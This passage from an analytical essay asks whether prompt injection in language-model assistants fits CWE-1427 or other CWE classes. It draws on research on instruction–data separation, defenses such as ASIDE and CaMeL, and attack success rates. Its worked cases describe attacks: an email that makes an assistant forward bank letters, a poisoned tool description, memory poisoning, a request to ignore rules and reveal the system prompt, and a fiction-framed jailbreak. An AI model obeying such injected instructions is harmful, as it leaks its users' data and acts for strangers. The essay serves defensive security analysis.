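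But one of the four criteria, the processing mechanism, counts against the match. A database executes input according to its syntax, while a model interprets natural language, and Singh and colleagues themselves write that prompt injection works through meaning and context. Many unrelated attacks share an entry point or a result, so a match on those criteria proves little. The processing mechanism matters most for a weakness class because the repair depends on it. Encoding web pages, parameterizing database queries and controlling how a program generates code are all good practice, but none of them would have stopped the email assistant from forwarding the bank's letters.

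Singh and colleagues also list defenses specific to models, such as separating system instructions from user content, marking external text as untrusted, and signing prompts cryptographically. A signature can prove that nobody has altered the developer's instructions, but it can't stop the model from also following instructions that an attacker puts in a part of the prompt that isn't meant to be signed.

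### The case against it

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that comparing the two flaws is dangerous. He had noticed that security professionals with a background in web applications often assumed the two were alike.

David C argues that in classic flaws such as SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, a system treats data as instructions. Because the system does process the two differently, developers can fix the flaw by enforcing that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to prioritize its instructions, or marking the data for it, imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that developers may never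 be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

The analogy is dangerous because a developer who accepts it may expect an equivalent of the parameterized query, buy a product sold as a way to stop prompt injection, and then give the model privileges that would be safe only if the product did stop it. David C advises developers to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and to limit what happens then. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a variation on the older confused deputy flaw.

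Language models process instructions and data as the same kind of tokens, but this doesn't prove that they can never separate the two. Computer memory also stores programs and data as the same kind of bits, and processor makers later added a way to mark regions of memory as not executable. The problem is harder for language models because an assistant must interpret what strangers write to be useful, whereas a processor can hold a photograph in non-executable memory without interpreting it. A complete repair is therefore unlikely with current designs. David C reaches roughly the same conclusion, writing that there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the same way.

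MITRE still ranked SQL injection second among the most dangerous weaknesses in 2025, which qualifies his account that such attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rare in websites because a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. A complete repair helps only where programmers use it. The two flaws still differ, because a website with SQL injection lacks a known repair, while an email assistant may be open to prompt injection even if its developer has taken every known precaution.

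David C also describes the mistake differently from CWE-1427. He says developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. Joining them may be unavoidable, but developers can correct their misplaced trust in the response.

### Input as a program

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, helps clarify the disagreement. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus developed it in the early 2010s, before prompt injection was a concern. They argued that all input acts as a program for whatever interprets it. Even a picture file determines which parts of an image viewer's code run, in what order and how often, and a malicious picture can make the viewer behave in ways its programmers never intended. On this view, the line between data and instructions matters less than how much computation an input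 can direct.

LangSec therefore advises developers to define acceptable inputs as a formal language and to keep that language as simple as the task allows. A recognizer should then accept or reject each input as a whole before any other code acts on it. Simplicity matters because a recognizer for a simple kind of language can always finish with the right answer. Once inputs are as expressive as a general programming language, no algorithm can decide in every case what an input will do.

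The corrected CWE Differentiator follows this advice exactly, since its pattern defines a very simple language. But for the email assistant, nobody has a formal description of the emails that leave the model's actions unchanged, so nobody can write a recognizer for them.

Singh and colleagues and David C are therefore both partly right. Prompt injection resembles command injection because untrusted input reaches a powerful interpreter, but it differs because nobody can specify which inputs are harmless. A strict follower of LangSec would call the email assistant badly designed. That judgment would rule out most uses of language models, but LangSec also suggests a better place for a recognizer, at the model's call to the sending tool, which has a fixed format with an address, a subject and a body. A short conventional program can parse the call completely and refuse any address that isn't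 in the user's contacts, without working out why the model chose it.

### How well do models separate instructions from data?

Without a grammar, researchers can still measure how far a model's behavior depends on where an instruction appears. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a formal definition. They treat a model *g* as a function of two arguments, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They then take a probe *x*, a piece of text that reads like a task, and place it in one argument or the other:

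`sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]`

Here *D* measures how different two distributions of outputs are, and *E* averages over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. If a model joins its two arguments and ignores where one ends, the two distributions match and the score is zero. A model that carries out the probe only when it appears among the instructions gets a high score.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a real model, so the researchers built a test with 9,160 cases. In one case, the model is told to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and a probe question asks what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is unlikely to appear in a sentiment analysis by accident. If it appears when the probe is in the passage, the model has answered a question it was only supposed to analyze. The practical separation score takes the cases where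 the answer appears when the probe is among the instructions, and measures the share of those where it does not appear when the probe is in the data. A utility score measures how often the model answers the probe when it is among the instructions.

| Model | No defense | Best prompt found | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% (83.3%) | 95.3% (96.6%) | Not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% (36.7%) | 92.4% (15.3%) | 95.0% (30.1%) |
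| Llama-3 8B | 30.8% (86.0%) | 49.8% (74.0%) | 98.4% (51.6%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.3% (83.3%) | 62.6% (59.7%) | 93.3% (16.5%) |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% (67.8%) | 52.6% (62.3%) | 95.5% (50.0%) |

*Separation score, with utility in parentheses.*

Without a defense, the nine models in the study had separation scores between 13.3% and 73.2%, and the more capable model in a family often did worse. The researchers suspect that weaker models ignore the probe because they struggle to do two things at once. Telling the models which part was data helped some greatly and others not at all. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behavior) raised separation above 90% in every model the researchers could train, but it also made the models worse at following legitimate instructions. After fine-tuning, Llama-2 answered only 16.5% of the probes it should have answered.

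Some of the low scores may be unfair, because the researchers put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, although developers train chat models to answer users. GPT-4's score may be too high, because the researchers used GPT-4 to generate much of the test. All nine models are now old. The study's lasting contribution is its definition of separation, which shows how a model's separation differs from a database's. A parameterized query is safe for every input, whereas a separation score is an average over a chosen set of inputs, which in this study contains only harmless questions. GPT-4 scored 95.3% but still obeyed the probe in hundreds of cases, and an attacker would look for those cases.

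Zverev and colleagues also show that the failure can occur without an attacker. They told a model acting as an email client to summarize messages and never obey requests inside them. When a message about a team-building event asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, the model called the sending function. The message wasn't malicious, so a vulnerability class that requires malicious input would miss this failure, even though it has the same cause as a deliberate attack.

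### Building the distinction into the model

If the problem is that a model receives all its input in the same form, an obvious remedy is to change the form. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" normally gets the same embedding in a system prompt as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the word's role from context.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) gives each token two possible embeddings. Tokens in instructions keep the ordinary embedding. For tokens in data, the model groups the numbers in the embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, and it labels every data token in a way that no wording can imitate. The product has to mark for the model which tokens are data. This is easy for an email program because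 everything in an incoming message counts as data.

The researchers built six models of this kind from open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions, without any attacks. For comparison, they trained standard versions of the same models, using markers and a prompt to identify the data. Separation scores rose by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, with little loss of usefulness in most of the models. Average success rates for indirect injection also fell:

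- from 14.7% to 4.9% in a test based on text documents;
- from 15.3% to 8.8% in a similar test based on code;
- from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36% in two versions of another benchmark.

Direct injection fell less, by about nine percentage points in two tests and hardly at all in two others.

Two further experiments help explain the results. In the first, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with perfect accuracy at the model's first layer, whereas in standard models the two became reliably distinguishable only after several layers. In the second, the researchers gave the injected text the embeddings meant for instructions, without changing its wording. The models then followed it almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation itself caused part of the resistance.

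Ye and colleagues had found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking follows style more than markers, which left open whether an unmistakable label would solve the problem. In these experiments, every token had such a label, and attacks in the hardest tests still succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The model could act against the role information it was given, which differs from SQL, where a database server can't execute a parameter as a command. The method may work better in larger models or with training against attacks, and the researchers tested only single exchanges, not long tasks with many tools.

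### Keeping untrusted text away from the controls

Other researchers leave the model as it is and change the program around it. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. A quarantined model extracts the information the program needs from the untrusted material but can't call any tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies security rules before each tool call.

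Suppose the email assistant worked this way and the user asked for a summary of the morning's messages. The privileged model would write a program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarize them, and displays the result. Only the quarantined model would read the stranger's line. The line could still spoil the summary, but it could not cause mail to be sent, because the program has no step that sends mail and an email cannot add one.

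This is a real counterpart to the parameterized query. The privileged model's program corresponds to the template, since its structure is final before any untrusted text arrives, and the emails correspond to the parameter. The guarantee covers the steps the program takes and doesn't depend on how either model responds to clever wording. A developer can check it by examining ordinary code.

It also has the parameterized query's limitation in a more serious form. If the user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's latest email, the program includes a sending step, and an untrusted message supplies the address. The interpreter can track where the address came from and prompt the user to confirm it. But if the user wants the assistant to follow whatever instructions the office manager sends, nobody can write the program in advance, because its structure depends on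 those messages. This limitation matters more for assistants because many people want one that can act on requests they haven't read yet, while a website rarely needs its visitors to write SQL.

David C recommends a simpler rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger has no right to read the user's bank letters or send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's message shouldn't be able to do either. The rule would prevent the theft, but if applied strictly, it would also stop the assistant from replying to a customer until the user or some other check restored its privileges.

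### Success rates in 2026

Models have become much harder to fool. In *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, The Decoder reported a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rival models did worse, with rates of up to 92%. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) of February 5, 2026 gave a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without additional safeguards. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

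Later models resisted prompt injection far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for browser agents. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, rates the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reports, so Opus 5's rates are a fair guide to those of Opus 5.5. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In another September 2026 card, Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

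Progress has not been steady across models and tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and noted comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Yet in a Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder, Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of only 2.6%, better than Opus 4.8. Whether a model has improved can depend on the test and on the model it replaces. Hong and colleagues make the same point about jailbreaks, where a success rate reflects the attack, the defenses and the method of judging as well as the model.

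The figures for repeated attempts are the most informative for security. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that attacks almost never worked in some scenarios but eventually worked in others, which an attacker can look for. Attackers don't choose at random, but even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, the perfect result would still be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

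These rates are low enough that they might change how a careful business uses an email assistant. But they are a different kind of evidence from the argument for parameterized queries, which needs no trials because it covers every input. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### What "improper neutralization" can mean

The phrase "improper neutralization" implies that proper neutralization is possible, which is true for some inputs to a language model. The CWE Differentiator can accept only a number, and any product can block forged role markers. If a developer neglects either measure, CWE-1427 describes the mistake accurately. For free text such as email, the phrase has at least three possible meanings, and they lead to different labels.

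On a strict reading, a product has this weakness if some input can still act as an instruction. Every product that lets a current model read strangers' text would then have it. Analysts would agree on the label, but it wouldn't distinguish reckless designs from cautious ones. The maker could eliminate the weakness only by removing the model or its access to that text.

The phrase could instead refer to a standard of care, so that a product would have the weakness if its maker had neglected measures known to help, such as marking external text or choosing a model that resists injection well. This is fairer to makers, but analysts would need a threshold. An attack success rate of 5% after 15 attempts might have seemed excellent in early 2026 and inadequate by September, so the right label for an unchanged product could depend on the date. Analysts could also disagree about whether a missing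 precaution would have mattered.

The phrase could also cover the whole route from the input to its consequences. On this reading, a product neutralizes a stranger's message if the message can't cause a sensitive action without approval from the user or from ordinary code. An analyst can check this by tracing each path from untrusted text through the model to a tool. The email assistant fails because nothing checks the model's call before the email is sent, and the repair is to add that check. This reading has a respectable precedent in the parameterized query, which also leaves the input unaltered and limits what it can do.

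However, it fits the current entry poorly. In CWE-1427, MITRE attributes the mistake to how a product constructs its prompt, but a maker could add an approval step without changing the prompt. The approval step also wouldn't help if the stranger's message made the assistant misreport what the bank had written. The assistant can cause that harm without using a tool, and the only protection inside the product is the model's own resistance, which developers can measure but can't yet guarantee.

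## Would another existing weakness class fit better?

CWE has older entries about misplaced trust, excessive privileges and missing checks. Several describe parts of prompt injection without relying on the idea of neutralization, and eight are plausible alternatives to CWE-1427. The email assistant example isn't enough to choose among them, because an entry that fits it may exclude other attacks or include failures with a different cause.

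### Five test cases

1. Override: a user tells a chat assistant to ignore its developer's rules and reveal its system prompt. CIRCL lists a real example from November 2026, in which logged-in users of a product called OpsTree REMS could make its chat assistant disclose its hidden instructions.
2. Email: a stranger's message makes the email assistant forward the user's bank letters.
3. Tool description: the user connects the assistant to another company's calendar tool. The product adds the tool's description to the prompt so that the model knows how to call it. The description also tells the model to forward the user's bank letters to the tool's maker before checking any appointment.
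4. Saved memory: the assistant can save notes about its user's preferences. A stranger's message gets it to note that the user wants bank letters forwarded to an accountant, whose address is really the stranger's. A week later the user asks for help sorting some letters from the bank. The product adds the saved notes to the prompt, and the assistant forwards the letters.
5. Jailbreak: a user gets a chatbot to write out a dangerous recipe by presenting the request as part of a novel.

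The jailbreak is the only case in which the chatbot does not confuse data with instructions, since it correctly identifies the source of the request. This case tests whether an entry excludes failures with a different cause.

### The confused deputy

David C's description of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" refers to a problem that Norm Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy told a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a system directory and let it write files there so it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

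The customer had no right to use the billing file, and the compiler had that right only for its own work. The compiler held authority from both the customer and the company but could not indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was for customers to hand over a capability, which combines a file's name with the right to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to hand over.

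The email assistant is in a similar position. It can read the bank's letters and send mail from the user's account, which the stranger can't do. However, Tymshare's customer was entitled to give the compiler a file name, while the stranger had no right to give the assistant orders. The assistant therefore misuses the user's authority, a mistake Hardy's story covers, but it also takes an instruction from the wrong person, which the story doesn't cover.

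The corresponding CWE entry is CWE-441. GCVE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, a copy of the entry as of December 2025, defines it as a product that "does not sufficiently preserve the original source of the request" before forwarding it to an outside party. The product then appears to be the source. Because forwarding is often legitimate, MITRE treats it as a vulnerability only under three conditions:

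- the product has different access from whoever sent the request;
- the attacker can't make the request directly;
- the attacker can create a request that the product doesn't intend to forward for them.

The email assistant meets all three. MITRE's main remedy is to keep the identity of whoever started a transaction and pass it unchanged to the target. In its example, untrusted code on a chip can't read certain protected registers, so it uses a memory controller to copy their contents to a location the code can read. The chip allows the copy because the request carries the controller's identity. In the corrected design, the controller passes on the code's identity instead, and the chip blocks the copy.

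Identifying the source of a request is harder with a language model than on the chip, where each request comes from one identifiable piece of code. When the email assistant calls its sending tool, it is responding to a sequence that contains the system prompt, the user's request and five messages, and nobody can reliably tell which sentence caused the call. A cautious product could attribute the call to the least trusted author in the sequence. This amounts to the privilege-dropping rule from Willison and Bista's discussion, and it would restrict legitimate replies in the same way. CaMeL can be more precise because ordinary code tracks the source of each value.

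CWE-441 still gives developers a mitigation that CWE-1427 doesn't list, which is to tell the tool who really made the request. Its drawback is its breadth. MITRE notes that the confused deputy may be a fundamental part of most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker. A website with SQL injection, for example, uses its own database access on a visitor's behalf. The entry is also a class, and MITRE asks analysts to look for a better fit among its children before using it.

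### Trusted and untrusted text in one place

Three entries come closer to the model's own mistake. MITRE's *CWE-349*, Acceptance of Extraneous Untrusted Data With Trusted Data, covers products that accept untrusted data alongside trusted data, "treating the untrusted data as if it were trusted". This describes data-instruction conflation better than CWE-1427 does, because it doesn't require special elements or assume that the developer could have made the text harmless. It is a base entry, and MITRE allows analysts to use it.

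CWE-349 fits this case imperfectly. In one of its examples, extra data in a signature lets an attacker forge a certificate. That data serves no purpose, so a program can reject it. The stranger's message is not "extraneous" in that sense, because the user asked the assistant to read it. The parent class, CWE-345, concerns insufficient verification of authenticity, but the message may be entirely authentic. Even if the product proved cryptographically that the stranger wrote it, the model might still follow its instructions. MITRE also lists no mitigations for CWE-349, so a developer who looks it up won't learn what to do about the problem.

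MITRE's *CWE-501*, Trust Boundary Violation, covers a product that "mixes trusted and untrusted data in the same data structure or structured message". This arrangement makes programmers likely to trust unchecked data by mistake. In MITRE's example, a web application stores the name a visitor submits in its session record before checking that the visitor has logged in. Other parts of the program normally rely on that record, so a programmer who later reads the name from it may wrongly assume that someone has verified it.

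A prompt with role markers is a structured message, and it nearly always mixes the developer's text with somebody else's, so CWE-501 applies to almost every product built on a language model, including carefully designed ones. MITRE lists no mitigations for CWE-501 either, although the entry now refers to a guideline on process isolation (running code with different levels of trust in separate processes) from the Open Source Security Foundation's Python guide. CaMeL follows a similar principle when it keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

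CWE-501 is more useful when a product has a channel for untrusted text and doesn't use it. GCVE's *Trust Boundary Violation* lists an April 2026 advisory for OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers. Other programs could wake OpenClaw by sending it a message, and OpenClaw put the contents in the trusted system channel instead of treating them as an untrusted event. This was an ordinary programming mistake that a developer could find and fix in the code. In the email assistant, by contrast, the stranger's message was already in the right channel, marked as a tool result.

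MITRE's *CWE-75*, Failure to Sanitize Special Elements into a Different Plane, fits only some prompt injections. Network engineers distinguish the control plane, which carries instructions about how a system should behave, from the data plane, which carries its content. Prompt injection moves text from the data plane to the control plane, as the class's name suggests, but the definition covers only poor filtering of input for "special elements with control implications". A forged role marker is such an element, and a polite English sentence is not. MITRE recommends filtering these elements or choosing a technology that doesn't have the problem, but the email assistant could do the second only by giving up the language model.

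MITRE also discourages analysts from using CWE-75 and may withdraw it, because analysts can't easily distinguish it from CWE-74, the general entry for injection. Some still use it, and GCVE lists it for a July 2026 flaw in Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models. Users could type a tool call in JSON, a standard data format, and Langroid would run it without checking who had sent it. The error was in conventional code, which treated the user's text as a valid call, and it didn't require any error by the model. Because the flaw involves a fixed syntax and can be completely repaired, it is closer to SQL injection than to the email assistant's failure.

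### Limits on what the assistant can do

An analyst could focus on why the model's confusion had such serious consequences, rather than on the confusion itself. MITRE's *CWE-250*, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, covers a product that performs an operation "at a privilege level that is higher than the minimum level required". One of its examples is a file-transfer program with a memory error. On most systems the error is not a vulnerability, because the program has no special privileges for an attacker to gain, but on one operating system the program runs with extra privileges, which makes the error dangerous.

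The entry's alternate term, "Excessive Agency", comes from a list of risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The term covers both excessive functions and excessive permissions. In the April 2026 text, MITRE warned that the term might apply to several weaknesses and noted that designers of AI agents might use components with more privileges than the user intends.

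CWE-250 fits the email assistant well at the moment of the attack. The user asked only for a summary, which doesn't require the ability to send mail. MITRE advises developers to raise privileges as late as possible and drop them as soon as possible. A product that followed this advice would make the sending tool available only when the user asked to send something, so the stranger's line would have had no effect on the user's mail.

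But if the user asks the assistant to answer any message that needs a reply, the assistant needs the sending tool, and the same line from the stranger could cause the same theft. An analyst could still object that the assistant didn't need permission to write to unknown addresses, or to read the bank's letters while answering other people. Both restrictions are sensible, but whether a privilege is unnecessary depends on the task, which users often change.

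An example in MITRE's *CWE-862*, Missing Authorization, shows how a missing check differs from injection. A program looks up employee records with a parameterized query, so nobody can change the query's structure. But the program never checks whether the person asking may see the records, so an attacker can get them with an ordinary request. Similarly, an email assistant could let the wrong person use it even if its model never confused one person's instructions with another's.

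Which entry fits depends on who counts as the actor. If the actor is the stranger, the product made no check, and CWE-862 applies. If the actor is the user, whose account the assistant uses, the mail server did check and correctly found that the user may send mail. The problem is then that the wrong person was checked, which fits the parent entry, CWE-285 (Improper Authorization), better than an entry for a missing check. Either way, developers get useful guidance, because MITRE recommends checks that reflect an application's purpose as well as general access to its files. A rule that only the user can approve a new recipient would be such a check.

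MITRE marks CWE-862 as often prevalent in AI products, but its AI examples are mostly conventional software flaws. In one, a WordPress chatbot plugin lets anyone retrieve a secret key through an unprotected address. This flaw doesn't involve the chatbot's model. Even if many AI products were labeled CWE-862, we would therefore learn little about prompt injection.

### Misrecognition and failed protection

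Of the eight entries, only CWE-1039, which covers adversarial input to recognition mechanisms, is in MITRE's group of AI-specific weaknesses. It applies to input that makes a mechanism "detect a different, incorrect concept". An analyst could apply this to the email assistant by saying that the model detected an instruction where there was only data. In April 2026, the entry still carried a note in which MITRE came close to that reading, suggesting that the entry might belong with "recognition of input as an incorrect type". That grouping would put it beside CWE-704, which covers incorrect conversion between types of data.

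It is fair to describe conflation as treating a sentence of the wrong type as a command. However, the correct reading of a road sign doesn't depend on who put it up, whereas "forward the latest letters" is an instruction if it comes from the user and data if it comes from a stranger. The model may interpret the sentence correctly and misjudge only its author's authority. MITRE attributes CWE-1039 to choices made during optimization, which places the mistake in training. That description is accurate but incomplete, and it gives the maker of an email product little to change.

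MITRE's *CWE-693*, Protection Mechanism Failure, is the parent of CWE-1039 and covers any product without "sufficient defense against directed attacks". MITRE distinguishes three situations, and an email assistant could be in all of them. Protection is missing if the product has no approval step. It is insufficient if the product relies on role markers that an attacker can overcome. It is ignored if the product asks for approval of new messages but a developer forgot to include forwarded ones.

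These distinctions would help someone investigating the failure, but the CWE-693 label records only that a defense failed. MITRE discourages using the label because it is a pillar. Yet in the group for AI-specific weaknesses, MITRE told analysts in April 2026 that a high-level pillar or class might still apply to a weakness unique to AI.

MITRE also suspects that protection mechanisms can fail in quite different ways from the weaknesses they are meant to prevent, and says nobody has studied this comprehensively. The instruction hierarchy could be an example, since Ye and colleagues often defeated it with text in the right style. No entry beneath CWE-693 describes a learned ranking of speakers that can be defeated by imitation.

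### Comparing the entries

In the table, "yes" means an entry's definition covers the failure, and "partly" means it does so only on one reading of the definition or only for some versions of the attack.

| Entry | What it describes | Override | Email | Tool description | Saved memory | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-349, untrusted data with trusted data | The model's confusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
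| CWE-1039, adversarial input | The model's confusion | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| CWE-75, special elements | Confusion caused by syntax | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| CWE-501, trust boundary violation | The mixing that allows confusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| CWE-441, confused deputy | The missing limit on its powers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CWE-250, unnecessary privileges | The missing limit on its powers | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
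| CWE-862, missing authorization | The missing limit on its powers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| CWE-693, protection mechanism failure | Only the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The override doesn't fit the entries about power well because the assistant only writes text. It doesn't forward requests to another system, so it isn't a confused deputy. That would change if the assistant had a tool with access the user lacked. CWE-862 fits partly, since the user has no right to see the system prompt and the product doesn't check. But no check can hide the prompt from the model, which needs it to answer the user. The product could search each answer for pieces of the prompt, but the model might paraphrase or translate them. As with the joke agent in CWE-1427, the reliable fix is to keep secrets out of the prompt.

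Tool descriptions are a difficult case because they are supposed to contain instructions. A model should trust the maker of a calendar tool about date formats but ignore the maker's instructions about the user's mail. CWE-349 fits this case surprisingly well. One of MITRE's examples is a product that trusts another party's response without verifying that the party has authority over everything in it. Similarly, the calendar's maker has authority over how the calendar tool is used, but uses the tool's description to give instructions about mail.

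CWE-829 could also apply to the tool. It covers functionality that a product includes from an untrusted source, and MITRE warns that such functionality may be malicious or receive excessive privileges. But CWE-829 usually concerns code that runs, whereas the poisoned description could do damage even if the user never opened the calendar. Choosing CWE-829 would blame the decision to install the tool. If a product lets users connect any tool they like, it is unclear whether its maker or the user made that decision.

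The saved-memory case involves two failures a week apart. First, the stranger's message causes the assistant to save a false note, much as the email case causes it to send a letter. In the later session, the stranger's message is no longer in the prompt, but the note appears among the user's preferences. Even a model that respected every role marker would follow the note, because the marker would correctly show where it was stored but wrongly attribute it to the user.

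CWE-441 suits this case best, because the product failed to preserve the original source of the request. A developer could address this by storing the author of the triggering message with each note, or by asking the user before saving anything that came up while the assistant was reading a stranger's mail. However, an analyst who investigated only the later session would see an assistant obeying what looked like its user's wishes, and might miss the vulnerability or look for it in the memory store.

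CWE-1039 is marked "yes" for the jailbreak mainly because MITRE's text names jailbreaks. The definition fits if the chatbot failed to recognize a forbidden request in its fictional setting, but the chatbot may instead have recognized the request and complied. CWE-501 fits only in its wording, because the developer's rules and the user's request share a prompt. Even if the two were perfectly separated, the chatbot would still receive the same request from the same person.

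No class is marked "no" in the email column, so two analysts could agree on every fact of the email assistant's failure and still defensibly choose different labels. MITRE's mapping rules narrow the choice somewhat. They discourage CWE-75 and CWE-693, and they allow CWE-441, CWE-862 and CWE-1039 only with review. MITRE moved CWE-501 from base to class level in version 5.0, although its mapping note still calls it a base entry. That leaves CWE-349 and CWE-250 as the two base entries that analysts may use freely. CWE-349 describes the confusion but offers no repair, while CWE-250 offers a good repair only when the task didn't need the privilege.

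### The email assistant as a chain

Analysts can describe one failure with several CWE entries, combined as either a chain or a composite. MITRE defines a chain as a set of weaknesses that an attacker must be able to reach one after another to exploit a vulnerability. In a composite, all the weaknesses must be present at the same time.

MITRE's examples for CWE-862 (missing authorization) include a chain in which a program calls a function that enforces its access policy but ignores the return value (CWE-252). If enforcement fails, the program continues and gives an unauthorized person access. The unchecked value leads to the missing authorization, so checking it prevents both weaknesses. The examples for CWE-250 (excessive privileges) include a composite in which an application with high privileges lets a user choose a restricted file to process, fails to parse it, and prints some of its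 contents in the error message. The leak requires both the excessive privileges and the overly informative message (CWE-209), and neither causes the other.

The email assistant's failure forms a chain of four links:

1. The product adds the stranger's message to the prompt, and the model takes one line of it as an instruction (CWE-1427).
2. The product accepts the model's call to the sending tool without comparing it with what the user asked for (CWE-1426).
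3. The sending tool acts with the user's authority and has no record that a stranger's message led to the call (CWE-441).
4. The bank's letters reach the stranger (CWE-668, Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere).

CWE already contains parts of this chain. MITRE records that CWE-441 can lead to CWE-668, because a deputy gives an attacker access to resources that the attacker couldn't reach directly. MITRE also describes two of the real vulnerabilities listed under CWE-1427 as chains. The weakest part is CWE-1426, which MITRE discourages for mapping. An analyst could replace it with CWE-862 and describe the missing comparison as a missing authorization check.

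CWE-250 doesn't belong in the sequence, because the assistant had its sending privilege all along. It fits better as part of a composite. The theft required an assistant that could read private letters, was reading a stranger's text and could write to an outside address, all at the same time. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would have prevented the theft, even with the same model and the same message.

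Unlike a single label, the chain records both the model's confusion and the product's failure to contain it, and it gives a developer several places to intervene. Analysts who disagree over whether to use CWE-1427 or CWE-441 can include both. The chain also distinguishes the email assistant from the CWE Differentiator, whose chain would end after the first link, when the model writes a poem about parrots.

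### What a chain can hide

A critic could object that the chain makes its four links look equally fixable. In the unchecked return value example, the developer removes the rest of the chain by correcting the first mistake. The developer of the email assistant can make the first link less likely to fail but can't remove it while the assistant reads strangers' mail. CWE asks analysts for the root cause, so anyone who has to pick one label for the chain will probably choose CWE-1427, whose top-rated advice is to sanitize the input.

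Suppose the maker adds an approval step for new recipients and declares the vulnerability fixed. That theft is no longer possible, but the model is as easy to mislead as before. If the maker later adds a tool for accepting calendar invitations or paying bills, a stranger's message might trigger that tool. Each new tool could bring another vulnerability with its own chain, and the maker couldn't tell from the separate records that every chain begins with the model being misled.

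The history of FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, offers a partial answer. An FTP client can use the PORT command to tell a server which address to connect to. An attacker can give the address of a third machine, and the server will connect to it. GCVE lists this "bounce" attack among the examples for CWE-441, under a 1999 CVE number, and attributes it to the protocol's design. A server's maker could not change the protocol for everyone, but could make the server compare the address in the command with the address of the user's session. In the same list, a 2005 record describes the lack of that comparison as a flaw in a particular server.

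CWE can therefore describe a product by the check it lacks, even when the product's maker doesn't control the source of the problem. The same approach would work for the sending tool. But the FTP check simply compared two addresses, and it prevented the bounce attack wherever a server applied it. An assistant needs a different check for each tool, and no comparable check exists for the wording of a summary.

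The FTP example also depended on an accurate description of the underlying flaw. The protocol was public, so anyone could read the definition of PORT and see what it permitted. The chain for the email assistant starts with CWE-1427, which attributes the model's confusion to how the product constructs its prompt. A maker who had taken every known precaution would still appear at the start of the chain as having built the prompt badly.

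An analyst could avoid this by starting the chain with CWE-349, which describes untrusted text treated as trusted and doesn't attribute the failure to how the prompt was constructed. The chain would be more accurate. But if the analyst also replaced CWE-1426 with CWE-862, as MITRE's mapping rules encourage, no label in the chain would show that the product contained a language model, which other people need to know.

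## Is the flaw in the model or in the product built around it?

A CWE label attributes a mistake to a product, but two companies may have built the email assistant. One trained the model, and the other wrote the software that fetches the mail, builds the prompt and carries out the model's calls. When the stranger steals the bank's letters, the software company can point out that it bought a model trained to treat tool results as information. The model's maker can reply that it never promised the training would always work, and that it didn't decide to let the model send mail without asking the user.

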